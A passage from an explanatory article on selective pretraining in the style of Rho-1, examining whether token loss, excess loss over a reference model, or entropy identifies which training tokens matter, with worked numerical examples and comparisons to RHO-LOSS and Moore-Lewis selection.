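# Selective pretraining in the style of Rho-1, and whether token loss shows which training data matters

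## How a language model learns from tokens and how its data is chosen

A large language model is a neural network that predicts which piece of text comes next. It acquires most of its abilities by practising this prediction on enormous quantities of text, so developers spend much of their effort deciding which text to use. Usually they choose among websites, books and code repositories, or throw out poor pages. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, proposed selecting individual words within a page. They argued that a model should learn to predict only some of the words, because practice on the others is wasted or even harmful. They identified the useful words by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicted each word, and reported gains of up to 30 percentage points on mathematics tests over ordinary training.

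The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft Research's podcast *Abstracts* (2024), on which one of the paper's authors explained the work. The paper also raised the broader question of whether loss shows which training data matters.

### Predicting the next token

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which an imagined model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". During training, the right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

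A language model learns different things from different tokens. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn some arithmetic from completing "The square root of 4 is", and a fact about literature from completing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. It may also learn to associate professors with men from many sentences that begin "The professor said that he".

Token loss turns each prediction into a number. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

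loss(xᵢ) = −ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and the tokens after the vertical bar are its context. The loss is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1. It is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats at 0.01. In the textbook example, the loss on "all" is 0.82. If the text had continued with "that" instead, the loss would have been 2.53.

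The training program processes tokens in large batches, about a million at a time in the Rho-1 experiments. For each batch in turn, it averages the tokens' losses, calculates how a small change in each model parameter would alter that average, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. In standard training, every token has the same weight in the average, whether it completes a proof or belongs to a website's menu. Researchers call this causal language modeling; a plainer name is "uniform training."

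Average loss can hide large differences between tokens. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of three tokens and 0.01 to a fourth. The average loss is 1.67 nats, and the fourth token accounts for over two thirds of the total. Researchers often report the exponential of the average loss, called perplexity, which in this case is about 5.3. Overall, the model did about as well as if it had guessed among five equally likely tokens at every step, but it did better than that on the first three tokens and much worse on the fourth.

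Uniform weighting is a choice, and a loss mask undoes it. The mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each token, that determines which losses count:

average loss = (m₁·loss(x₁) + … + m_N·loss(x_N)) / (m₁ + … + m_N)

Weizhu Chen, a co-author of the Rho-1 paper, told Microsoft Research that no model could be expected to predict some text, such as a parcel's serial number in a delivery notice. If the mask is zero at those positions, the model's errors on the digits no longer contribute to changes in its parameters. If the mask keeps 60 percent of the tokens in a batch, the weight of each remaining token in the average loss rises by two thirds.

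A masked token stays in the text, however. The model isn't trained to predict the serial number, but it still uses the number as context when it predicts what follows. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) distinguishes loss masking from removal, which also replaces the unwanted token with a placeholder so that the model is never given it as input. Removal breaks the coherence of the surrounding text, which masking preserves. Lin and colleagues used masking and called their version selective language modeling.

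Lin and colleagues used continual pretraining for their mathematics experiments. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text, and continual pretraining trains the resulting model further in the same way, often on a specialised subject. They took two existing models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, and continued training them on OpenWebMath, a collection of about 14 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. Both models had already learned a great deal of English and some mathematics, so the experiments give more direct evidence about what such a model should be trained on next than about what a new model should be trained on first.

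### Sources, documents and tokens

Data selection matters to developers because pretraining collections are too large for anyone to read through by hand. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, at around 250 billion pages. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a single model was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens.

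The broadest decision is how much of the training text should come from each source, such as the general web, code or scientific papers. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small open model whose developers combined four public collections into a mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80 percent of it from the web. Developers can also repeat a source they value or use only part of one they trust less, a practice known as data mixing.

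Developers choose documents within a source. One of the four collections in the OPEN-1B mix was FineWeb-Edu, in which an automatic classifier scored each page for educational quality. The team kept pages with a score of at least 3, about a quarter of the total. Such filtering keeps or discards whole pages, so it can keep the advertisements and user signatures around a good explanation of calculus and discard a useful paragraph on a bad page.

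Token selection tries to separate useful tokens from noise. Chen described it as the next step after page filtering, because some tokens in a page that a developer keeps may still be noise. Independent evidence suggests that small stretches of text can have their own effects on a model. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from English documents with only the occasional French phrase in them, yet researchers could still get basic French out of it. A filter that sorted whole pages by language would have labelled those pages English.

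Albalak and colleagues describe every selection method as a utility function, which gives each piece of data a score, and a selection mechanism, which uses the scores to decide what to select. For OPEN-1B, the score is educational quality and the mechanism is a cut-off at 3. In Rho-1, the score is excess loss, which is how much worse the model in training predicts a token than a reference model does, and the mechanism keeps the tokens with the highest scores in each batch. Documents can also be scored by loss, since a document's loss is the average over its tokens.

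### What it means for data to matter

Words like "quality" and "importance" leave open what a good score ought to track. A stricter definition starts from a comparison. Data matters, for a given model and a given test, to the extent that training with it changes the result. Written out, for a piece of data S in a collection D:

effect of S = result after training on D − result after training on D without S

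If the result is test accuracy, a positive effect means that S helped, a negative effect means that it hurt, and an effect near zero means that it made little or no difference, so the developer could have left it out. Researchers who study data attribution, the tracing of a model's behaviour back to its training examples, use a similar measure. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats the change in test loss when the data is left out as the natural "ground truth" that methods needing less computation try to approximate.

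By this definition, a text's importance depends on the test, the rest of the collection and the model. Medical articles matter a great deal for a medical exam but perhaps hardly at all for algebra. Deleting one of two identical pages may change nothing, even if the page is excellent. The model's effect is visible in the experiments of *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), where models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, did better when trained on unfiltered web text than on the output of any of five filters. The experiments used pools of at most 10 billion tokens, far below commercial scale, but they are enough to show that a page that doesn't help in a short training run may help in a long one.

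If leaving out a large dataset also shortens the training run, the dataset will look more valuable than it is, because the model without it trained for fewer steps. For this reason, *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) recommends keeping the number of training steps equal.

For single tokens, "without S" can mean either masking the token's loss or deleting the token from the text, and these may have different effects.

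### Why nobody measures it token by token

In principle, a developer could apply this definition directly by training the model again without the token and measuring the difference, but this takes too much compute to be practical. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on data attribution, used 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of just 50 training examples this way. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example.

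That method is impractical for individual tokens. Lin and colleagues needed about three and a half hours on 32 high-end processors to train their smaller model on 15 billion tokens. One such run for each of the 14 billion tokens in OpenWebMath would take the same processors more than five million years. These runs would measure only the effect of removing tokens one at a time, but a developer wants to know which set of tokens works best together.

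Noise is as serious an obstacle as the compute required. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models because they start from different random parameters and process the data in a different order. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models to compare 25 collections of text. Among their largest models, with a billion parameters, the standard deviation between repeat runs reached 2 percentage points of accuracy for some collections. The effect of one token is too small to detect amid that variation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that even a whole data point usually affects the finished model less than the variation from retraining does.

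Developers choose training data using a proxy, a score that is easier to compute than the data's effect on the trained model. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) formalizes this substitution. The goal is to find the subset of data that produces the model with the highest score on an evaluation. Finding it directly would require training a model on every candidate subset, so developers instead look for the subset that scores highest on some metric of the data itself.

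A small training run can serve as the proxy for comparing whole collections. Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking collections by the performance of models with 150 million parameters picked the better of two for the billion-parameter model about 80 percent of the time. They could check this because they had trained the large models as well. There are far too many tokens to give each one even a tiny training run, but loss is a tempting score for them because the training program has to compute it anyway.

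### The argument for selecting by loss

A proxy can be easy to compute and still be inaccurate. To conclude from a token's loss that the token matters, a developer has to accept five premises.

1. Token loss, or its course over training, separates learnable tokens from noise. Lin and colleagues followed the losses of individual tokens through a training run. When they inspected tokens whose loss kept fluctuating, they found that most came from chaotic text, such as gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references.

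2. Comparison with a reference model finds the tokens worth learning. If a model trained on carefully chosen text predicts a token well and the model in training does not, the gap suggests that the token is learnable and that it resembles the text the developer wants. Lin and colleagues present this as the intuition behind their method.

3. Training on those tokens alone gives a better model because of the selection. The word "because" is essential. A model may improve for other reasons, and the premise requires that the choice of tokens did the work. Lin and colleagues went as far as to suggest that the unselected tokens may damage performance.

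4. Removing a token's loss removes its effect. Chen spoke of getting the model to "ignore" unwanted tokens. The premise holds that masking achieves this even though the tokens remain on the page and the model goes on reading them.

5. The score stays a good guide once developers choose data by it. A score may track usefulness in an ordinary collection and stop doing so in a collection that someone has assembled to maximise it. Lin and colleagues touched on this danger in their discussion of limitations. They saw the loss on unselected tokens rise significantly and had observed no harm from it, but they suggested that adding some general pretraining loss might guard against overfitting.

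Together, the premises imply that a developer can train a better model by using loss to choose which tokens it learns from. But one premise can be true while another is false. A reference model might identify learnable tokens very well even if masking the others does little to improve the trained model, and a method might raise test scores for reasons unrelated to its choice of tokens.

The same reasoning applies to whole documents, except that the fourth premise is unnecessary because a developer who drops a document removes its text along with its loss. The other four premises are still needed.

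## What the loss on a single token can show

A model may have a high loss on a token because nobody could have predicted it, or because the model hasn't yet learned something that would have made it predictable. More training helps only in the second case. The first premise, that token loss separates learnable tokens from noise, therefore depends on whether a developer can tell these two causes apart. In theory, an exact formula separates them, but it applies to the average loss over all the tokens that might have come next, and a text contains only one of those tokens.

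### Entropy and the model's error

Suppose that in a certain context the next token is A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.1. Call these true probabilities p and the model's own probabilities q. The loss is ln(1/q) for whichever token occurs, so the expected loss is the average of ln(1/q) over the three tokens, weighted by p. Because ln(1/q) = ln(1/p) + ln(p/q), this average splits into two sums over all tokens w:

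expected loss = Σ p(w) · ln(1/p(w)) + Σ p(w) · ln(p(w)/q(w))

The first sum, 0.80 nats in the example, is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how uncertain the next token is given the context. The model's probabilities don't appear in it, so training can't change it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes it as strictly a property of the data.

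The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the true distribution. It is the extra loss caused by the model's wrong probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only if q equals p. A model that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have a divergence of 0.09 nats and an expected loss of 0.89 nats.

Irreducible loss is what remains when the divergence is zero. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) illustrates this with an omniscient predictor, which assigns the true probabilities and still has a loss above zero. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes that bigger models and more data can shrink only the divergence.

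Researchers can estimate this floor for a whole collection of data by training models with increasing amounts of compute, plotting the average loss and fitting a curve that levels off. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets the level the curve approaches as an estimate of the data's entropy, given some assumptions about what would happen with unlimited data and compute. The fit gives only one constant for each kind of data, so it doesn't show how the entropy is spread over individual tokens.

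The loss on a single token is even harder to interpret. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) treats the loss on one word as only an empirical estimate of the expected loss. Because the true distribution is the one human writers follow, the paper concludes that nobody can tell how much of the loss is entropy and how much is the model's error without asking humans.

### One draw from many possible continuations

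A single token is one draw from the true distribution, so its loss can be high even when the model's probabilities are correct. If an event has a probability of 1 percent and the model assigns it that probability, the loss is still 4.6 nats whenever the event occurs, although there is no error for further training to correct.

A high loss on one token doesn't show that the context was hard to predict, because the same loss can occur in very different contexts. When a hundred continuations are equally likely, a perfect model has a loss of 4.6 nats every time. If instead one continuation has a probability of 99 percent and a single alternative has the remaining 1 percent, the entropy is only 0.06 nats, but a perfect model still has a loss of 4.6 nats when the alternative occurs.

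A bad model can also have a lower loss on a single token than a model with the true probabilities, just by chance. If the bad model gives C a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.1, and C occurs, its loss is 0.11 nats, against 2.30 for the perfect model. The perfect model still has the lower loss on average.

Averaging the loss over many occurrences of the same context would address this. That is possible when the context is a single common word, but a context of several hundred words almost never recurs. Using a shorter context changes what is measured, because the entropy of the next token depends on how much of the preceding text is included. For example, a telephone number at the bottom of a web page may be impossible to guess from the preceding line but completely predictable from a context that includes the top of the page, where the same number appears.

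### Tokens that loss cannot tell apart

The level of the loss has little to do with what a model could learn. For example, suppose the model has narrowed the next token to a set of options but assigns them equal probability.

| Token | Loss | What further training can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a coin toss | 0.69 nats (2 options) | Nothing |
| Minute in a timestamp | 4.1 nats (60 options) | Almost nothing |
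| Two digits of a telephone number | 4.6 nats (100 options) | The model can memorise this number if it recurs |
| A rare fact, such as who founded a village | 4.6 nats (100 plausible names) | The model can memorise this fact if it recurs |
| The deciding step of a proof | 4.6 nats (100 plausible steps) | The model may learn a method that works in other proofs |

A developer who kept only tokens with high losses would keep the proof, but also the timestamp and the telephone number. Discarding those tokens instead would remove all three and leave the coin toss.

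Tracking the loss during training helps distinguish some of these cases. The loss on new timestamps stays high, while the loss on the telephone number falls if the number appears often enough in the training data. But the loss on the rare fact falls in the same way, because the model can't infer either one and has to memorise both. The fact matters more only because someone is more likely to ask about it, and that depends on the test.

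Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, trained a model of about 100 million parameters on questions whose answer was a single bit. For one type of question, they drew the answer at random once and then fixed it, so that the model could memorise it. For the other type, they drew a new answer every time. A marker at the start of each question showed its type. In the examples they present, the model initially gave both possible answers about the same probability for both types of question. When the researchers put the question and an answer into the prompt beforehand, the model adopted that answer for the fixed type and ignored it for the random type. The model had therefore represented the distinction internally, even though it didn't show in the model's first predictions, and hence in its losses.

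If only one step completes the proof, a reasoner with unlimited computing power could work it out, so the entropy is zero and the whole loss counts as the model's error. But a small model may be unable to do the calculation, however long it trains. For this reason, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that what counts as random depends on the observer's computing power. Their extreme case is the pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short secret key into a long sequence. The sequence contains no more true randomness than the key, but no efficient algorithm without the key can predict it noticeably better than by guessing. They prove that for such an algorithm the sequence has almost the maximum possible entropy and almost no structure to learn. The formula therefore counts as model error some loss that no practical training could remove.

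Finzi and colleagues propose measuring the learnable part of a dataset separately, and call this measure epiplexity. Among all programs that run within a given computing limit, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the program plus the data. Epiplexity is the length of that program. It can be roughly estimated by training a model and taking the area between its loss curve and its final loss. Configuration files full of randomly generated access keys have almost no epiplexity, although a model's loss on the keys stays high. This gives some support to the idea that the way loss changes during training carries information that its level does not. However, epiplexity applies to whole datasets rather than tokens, and Finzi and colleagues caution that it doesn't show whether the learnable structure is relevant to a particular task.

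A low loss is an equally poor sign that a token is useless. In the context with A, B and C, a model that has learned the true probabilities has a loss of only 0.36 nats on A, but it still needs to train on A to keep those probabilities. After every prediction, training raises the score of the token that occurred in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. A's score therefore rises by 0.3 units in the 70 percent of cases where A occurs, and falls by 0.7 units in the other 30 percent. These changes cancel out on average, so the model's probabilities stay the same. If a developer masks A whenever it occurs because its loss is low, only the decreases remain, and the model begins to unlearn A.

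### The four loss trajectories in Rho-1

Lin and colleagues based their case for selection partly on how the losses of individual tokens change during ordinary training. They trained TinyLlama-1.1B on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath with uniform training and saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every billion. They then measured each checkpoint's loss on the same validation text of about 320,000 tokens.

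The Rho-1 paper fitted a straight line to each token's losses across checkpoints and compared the line's two ends. It classed a token as going from high to low if the fitted loss fell by more than 0.2, and from low to high if it rose by more than 0.2. It classed the remaining tokens as high or low throughout by whether their loss at the last checkpoint was above or below the average for all tokens. The loss was low throughout for 51 percent of tokens, fell for 26 percent, rose for 12 percent and was high throughout for 11 percent.

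Lin and colleagues concluded that the model had already learned the 51 percent of tokens whose loss stayed low. They thought that the 11 percent whose loss stayed high probably reflected high "aleatoric uncertainty", meaning randomness in the text itself. The result establishes that average loss can fall smoothly while the losses on individual tokens follow very different paths, and that most tokens contribute little to the fall. It is less clear whether the result separates learnable tokens from noise.

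The classes are defined more loosely than their names suggest. A token whose fitted loss fell from 9 nats to 8.7 would count as going from high to low. A token counts as "low throughout" if its loss changed little and ended below average. Such a token may still not be well predicted, because a few very high losses can pull the average up.

The randomness of single draws also affects the classes. Suppose a model starts by giving A, B and C a probability of one third each, so that the loss on any of them is 1.10 nats, and then learns the true probabilities perfectly. Its average loss falls to 0.80. The loss on A falls to 0.36, but the loss on B rises to 1.61 and the loss on C to 2.30. In this context, 30 percent of the validation tokens would show a rising loss even though the model's predictions had improved. Lin and colleagues called the rise they observed in 12 percent of tokens "unexpected",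 but some of it may have this explanation. Some may also be forgetting, since TinyLlama was moving from general text to mathematical web pages, and the percentages don't show how much of the rise comes from each cause.

If the researchers had started measuring only after the model had learned these probabilities, A's loss would have been low throughout and C's might well have been high throughout. Both tokens follow the same context, and the model has learned the same probabilities for it, so the losses would differ only because of which token was drawn.

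A falling loss is better evidence than a flat or rising one. The model doesn't train on validation text, so a fall across many validation tokens shows that it has learned something that carries over to new pages. But a developer would be tempted to discard the tokens whose loss stays flat or rises.

Lin and colleagues found that the tokens with fluctuating losses included gibberish and timetables, but also common conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks in normal text. They acknowledged that fluctuation in these ordinary tokens may be a normal part of training. Inspecting selected examples can suggest that noise causes fluctuation, but it doesn't show how often a fluctuating token is noise.

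Rho-1's selection rule doesn't use these four classes, which a researcher can assign only after training ends. The loss trajectories motivated the method, but a weakness in them wouldn't settle whether the rule works.

### Whether larger models learn the hard tokens

A token that stays hard for a model of 1.1 billion parameters might be noise or too difficult for a model of that size. One way to find out is to look at larger models. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) tracked about 102,000 tokens from books through the training of OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

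Xia and colleagues sorted tokens by the trend in perplexity and described those with a flat trend as "already learned". Lin and colleagues dispute that description because a token's loss can also stay flat at a high level. This is a fair objection to the definition, which depends only on whether the perplexity changes, not on its level. But when Xia and colleagues inspected their flat tokens, they found mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation, which a model could plausibly have mastered early. Their criteria were also stricter than those of Lin and colleagues. A token counted as flat only if its perplexity started and ended within 5 percent of its average, or about 0.05 nats of loss, and some 40 percent of tokens fitted none of the three trends. Lin and colleagues put every token into a class, so their flat classes include tokens whose losses swing widely.

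Xia and colleagues picked out the tokens whose perplexity rose in a 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first tenth of training. In larger models, the perplexity of the same tokens rose at first and then fell. A developer who excluded these tokens because of their rising perplexity in the small model would have discarded something that larger models later learned. The researchers couldn't determine what the tokens had in common from their parts of speech or their positions in the text.

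Other results from the same experiments support using the small model as a guide. Tokens whose loss had levelled off in the 1.3-billion-parameter model had also levelled off in the larger ones, and models of different sizes made similar predictions once they had reached the same overall perplexity. A lower loss in a larger model also doesn't prove that there was something worth learning. When Xia and colleagues replaced every token in a text with a random one, larger models still had lower perplexity on the result. They attribute this to larger models being better at matching the distribution of tokens in the context, even when the context is random.

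Ahdritz and colleagues tested more directly whether a small model's uncertainty predicts a large one's. They used Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, so the large model couldn't have memorised them. Overall, the entropies of the small and large models' predictions were strongly correlated, and where LLaMA 7B was uncertain, the 30B and 65B versions usually were too. This supports a rough version of the first premise.

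The correlation is much less useful for choosing among the hard tokens. The researchers took tokens on which the 7-billion-parameter model had roughly the same entropy, and split them into those where the 65-billion-parameter model's entropy was near zero and those where it was about as high as the small model's. They then tried to predict each token's group, and measured success as the probability of ranking a random token from the first group above one from the second. The small model's entropy scored 0.54, where guessing would score 0.5. A simple classifier using the small model's internal activations scored 0.93.

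That classifier's task was easier than the one a developer would face, because the researchers had left out the borderline tokens. With those included, it was right about 75 percent of the time. Still, the small model evidently contained much information about which tokens were learnable, and the single number measuring its uncertainty captured almost none of it. The tokens on which only the large model was certain tended to be dates, names of people and technical terms, much like the rare facts in the table above.

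Even the large model only approximates the true distribution, so its uncertainty may come from randomness in the text or from the limits of a model with 65 billion parameters. How much noise there is to remove may also depend on the size of the model being trained. Lin and colleagues allowed that very large models might learn to concentrate on useful data without any selection.

### Selecting on the outcome

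Selecting training tokens by loss turns the randomness of single draws into a bias. Suppose a developer masks every token with a loss above 2 nats, hoping to remove noise. A model with the true probabilities has losses of 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats on A, B and C, so the developer masks C every time it occurs and keeps A and B. Among the remaining tokens, A makes up 0.7/0.9 and B 0.2/0.9, so the model learns probabilities of 0.78, 0.22 and 0 for A, B and C.

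C was the correct continuation a tenth of the time. If the three tokens were diagnoses following a list of symptoms, the model would learn that the rarest illness never occurs.

The rule can't correct this mistake, because it excludes tokens with high loss, and the loss on C rises as the model's probability for C falls. The developer may not notice the mistake, because the average loss on the kept tokens improves from 0.64 to 0.53 nats. But the average loss on the full text rises from 0.80 to 1.17 nats by the time the model's probability for C has dropped to 0.001.

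The bias arises because the rule's decision to train on a token depends on which token occurred. Excess loss also depends on which token occurred, so Rho-1 could in principle have the same kind of bias, although subtracting the reference model's loss changes which tokens could be affected.

A rule based on entropy avoids the problem. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, offer both kinds of score in a single method. Their entropy score is calculated from the model's own probabilities alone:

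entropy of the prediction = Σ q(w) · ln(1/q(w))

The rule doesn't depend on which token actually comes next. In any given context it either keeps A, B and C or masks all three, so the tokens it keeps still occur in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The model gets less training in the contexts that the rule masks, but in the others the distribution it learns from is undistorted.

A drawback of entropy is that it doesn't reveal confident mistakes. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong capital city and 0.01 to the right one. The entropy is 0.06 nats, as low as if the model knew the answer, while the loss on the right answer is 4.6 nats. Bal and colleagues point out that their loss-based version also trains on confident errors, whereas their entropy-based version depends only on how uncertain the model is.

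Researchers disagree about whether to favor tokens with high or low entropy. Bal and colleagues train on the tokens with the highest entropy, on the grounds that the model has most to learn where it is uncertain. In a side experiment, Lin and colleagues gave preference to tokens on which a reference model had low entropy, reasoning that a model still uncertain about a token after pretraining probably won't learn it. A model can have the same entropy on a rare fact, which fits Bal and colleagues' reasoning, as on a timestamp, which fits Lin and colleagues'.

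## Comparing a model's loss with a reference model's

A model's loss on a timestamp can be as high as its loss on the deciding step of a proof, but a second model may be able to tell the two apart. If the second model knows some algebra, it will predict the proof step better than the first model does, but it will be no better at guessing the timestamp. Excess loss measures this gap:

excess loss(xᵢ) = loss of the model in training on xᵢ − loss of the reference model on xᵢ

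The subtraction removes the main obstacle to interpreting a single model's loss. Averaged over the tokens that might follow a context, each model's loss is the entropy plus that model's divergence from the true distribution. The entropy is the same for both models, so it cancels:

expected excess loss = divergence of the model in training − divergence of the reference model

A positive average shows that a better prediction was possible, because the reference model made one. That isn't enough to support the second premise, that this comparison finds the tokens worth learning. An average of zero can mean that both models predict well or equally badly, and some better predictions are of no use to the developer.

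### Selecting sentences with two language models

Researchers compared the losses of two models long before Rho-1. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, started with a small collection of text from the domain they cared about and a much larger general collection. They wanted to find the sentences in the large collection that best matched the small one. They trained one language model on the domain text and another on a sample of the general text, and gave each sentence s this score:

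score(s) = H_I(s) − H_N(s)

H_I is the sentence's average loss per word under the domain model, and H_N is its average loss per word under the general model. They kept the sentences with the lowest scores. Reversing the score's sign gives H_N − H_I, which is an excess loss averaged over a sentence, with the general model in place of the model in training.

Moore and Lewis justified the score with Bayes' rule. Suppose the general collection N contains a hidden part that follows the same distribution as the domain text I. Then the probability that a sentence belongs to the hidden part is

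P(hidden part | s) = P(s | I) · P(hidden part) / P(s | N)

P(hidden part) is the same for every sentence, so only the ratio P(s | I) / P(s | N) affects the ranking. Its logarithm is the difference between the two models' total losses. Earlier methods used the domain model's loss alone, which favors sentences that would have low loss under any model.

Averaging the loss per word turned out to be essential. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the difference in total log probability had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length, so selecting by it would have favored very short sentences. The difference in average loss had almost no correlation with length. Moore and Lewis found that selecting by the total difference was not significantly better than selecting at random.

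Moore and Lewis tested the method with the proceedings of the European Parliament as the domain and Gigaword, a collection of 3.4 billion tokens, as the general text. A model trained on all of Gigaword had a perplexity of 135 on new parliamentary text. Selecting training data by the domain model's loss alone reduced this to 124, using 36 percent of Gigaword. Selecting by the difference between the two models' losses reduced it to 101, using less than 7 percent. They acknowledged that they hadn't yet shown an improvement in an actual task, such as translation.

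*Data Selection with Fewer Words* (Axelrod, 2015) describes the method as preferring sentences that are like the target task and unlike the pool average. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) points out that if the task data and the pool come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero, so the method can't rank them. The score also can't reflect what a model in training has already learned, because neither of the two models used for scoring changes during selection.

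### Which example would most reduce held-out loss

In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) arrived at the same subtraction while looking for a way to estimate how much training on an example would reduce the model's loss on held-out data, which is data set aside from training. Their method, RHO-LOSS (for "reducible holdout loss"), selects labelled examples, such as pictures with their categories. At each training step, the program draws a large batch, typically of 320 examples, scores them all and trains on the top 32.

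A direct test would train a separate copy of the model on each of the 320 examples and measure every copy's loss on the held-out data. That would take far too long, but Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. Let D be the data that the model has learned from so far, H the held-out data and e a candidate example. P(H | D) is the probability that a model that has learned from D gives to the correct held-out labels. Then

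P(H | D, e) = P(H | D) · P(e | D, H) / P(e | D)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

reduction in loss on H from learning e = loss on e after learning D − loss on e after learning D and H

The left side would require 320 separate training runs. The right side requires only one model trained on the held-out data, and the program can then test that model on all 320 candidates.

The two sides are equal because information is symmetric. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to the right answer to a training question, and the same to the right answer to a held-out question that uses the same rule. Because the questions are related, it gives a probability of 0.45 to both answers being right. Learning either answer raises the probability of the other to 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, so the loss on the other falls by 0.59 nats. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021), an earlier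 version of the paper, describes the method as choosing the examples that provide the most information about the held-out labels.

A similar symmetry holds approximately for ordinary neural networks. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) shows that if a small training step on one example reduces the loss on another, a step on the second reduces the loss on the first by about the same amount. Both reductions are approximately the step size multiplied by the inner product of the two examples' gradients. This inner product measures how far the two examples push the parameters in the same direction.

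Bayes' rule gives an exact answer only for an ideal learner that updates its probabilities perfectly, so Mindermann and colleagues made three approximations. First, they used ordinary gradient training. Second, they trained the reference model on H alone, so that they could calculate its losses once and store them. Third, they used a smaller model as the reference. The result is the practical score:

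RHO-LOSS score = current model's loss on e − held-out model's loss on e

The second term is called the "irreducible holdout loss". Unlike the irreducible loss of a perfect predictor, it also includes the loss due to whatever the reference model failed to learn from the held-out data.

The researchers checked how much the approximations changed the ranking of examples. They used handwritten digits, with a tenth of the labels deliberately wrong, and compared each ranking with one from a compute-heavy method close to the ideal. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical ranking, was 0.76 after the first approximation, 0.63 after the second and 0.51 after the third. Part of the disagreement arose because the models being compared had trained on different data. Even so, the practical score was only a moderately good substitute for the ideal on an easy task.

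Following the formula more closely didn't always help. In one experiment, a fifth of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, were wrong. Updating the reference model on the selected examples, as the formula requires, gave a final accuracy of 86.1 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for a fixed reference model. Mindermann and colleagues explain that examples chosen to suit the model in training can gradually make the reference model worse. The derivation is therefore a good reason to try the score, but it doesn't fully explain why the practical version works.

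### Learnable, worth learning and not yet learnt

RHO-LOSS is designed to avoid three kinds of examples. If the model has already learned an example, its current loss is low, so the score is low. If an example has a random wrong label, the reference model can't learn to predict that label from the held-out data, so both losses are high and the difference is small. An unusual picture also has a high reference loss, because the held-out data contains few pictures like it. Mindermann and colleagues consider such a picture less worth learning, since training on it would do little to reduce the loss on the held-out data.

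A high reference loss can therefore mean that an example is noise or that the reference model saw too little similar data. The score penalizes the example in either case. This matters a great deal to anyone who needs the model to handle rare cases, but little to a developer who only wants high average accuracy on a test that resembles the held-out data. In one experiment, the researchers used a training set in which 80 percent of the pictures came from 20 percent of the categories. RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer pictures from the rare categories than random selection did. The researchers warned that selection could affect a model's performance on minority groups, for better or worse.

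When a tenth of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, uniform training reached 85 percent accuracy and RHO-LOSS reached 91. Choosing the examples with the highest current loss reached only 28 percent, because it favored mislabeled examples. Choosing those with the lowest reference loss reached 62 percent, because it avoided the mislabeled examples but did not skip pictures the model had already learned. Subtracting the reference loss from the current loss, as RHO-LOSS does, therefore worked better than using either loss alone.

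The largest experiment used Clothing-1M, which contains over a million pictures of clothes from the web, many with wrong labels. RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than uniform training, averaged over several network designs. With the ResNet-50 design, RHO-LOSS reached a final accuracy of 72 percent, against 70 for uniform training. The reference model was only 62 percent accurate and had trained on a tenth of the data, so a reference model can be useful without being better overall than the model it guides.

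Counting only training steps overstates the saving, because the program also has to compute losses for the examples it discards. RHO-LOSS used 2.7 times fewer arithmetic operations when the researchers included those needed to train the reference model. They argue that developers with spare machines could still save time by scoring examples in parallel.

They also reported gains on two language tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether its sentiment is positive. For both, they fine-tuned a pretrained model to classify sentences. These results show that the score can work on text, but not that it helps a model learn to predict text.

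### A test with a fixed time budget

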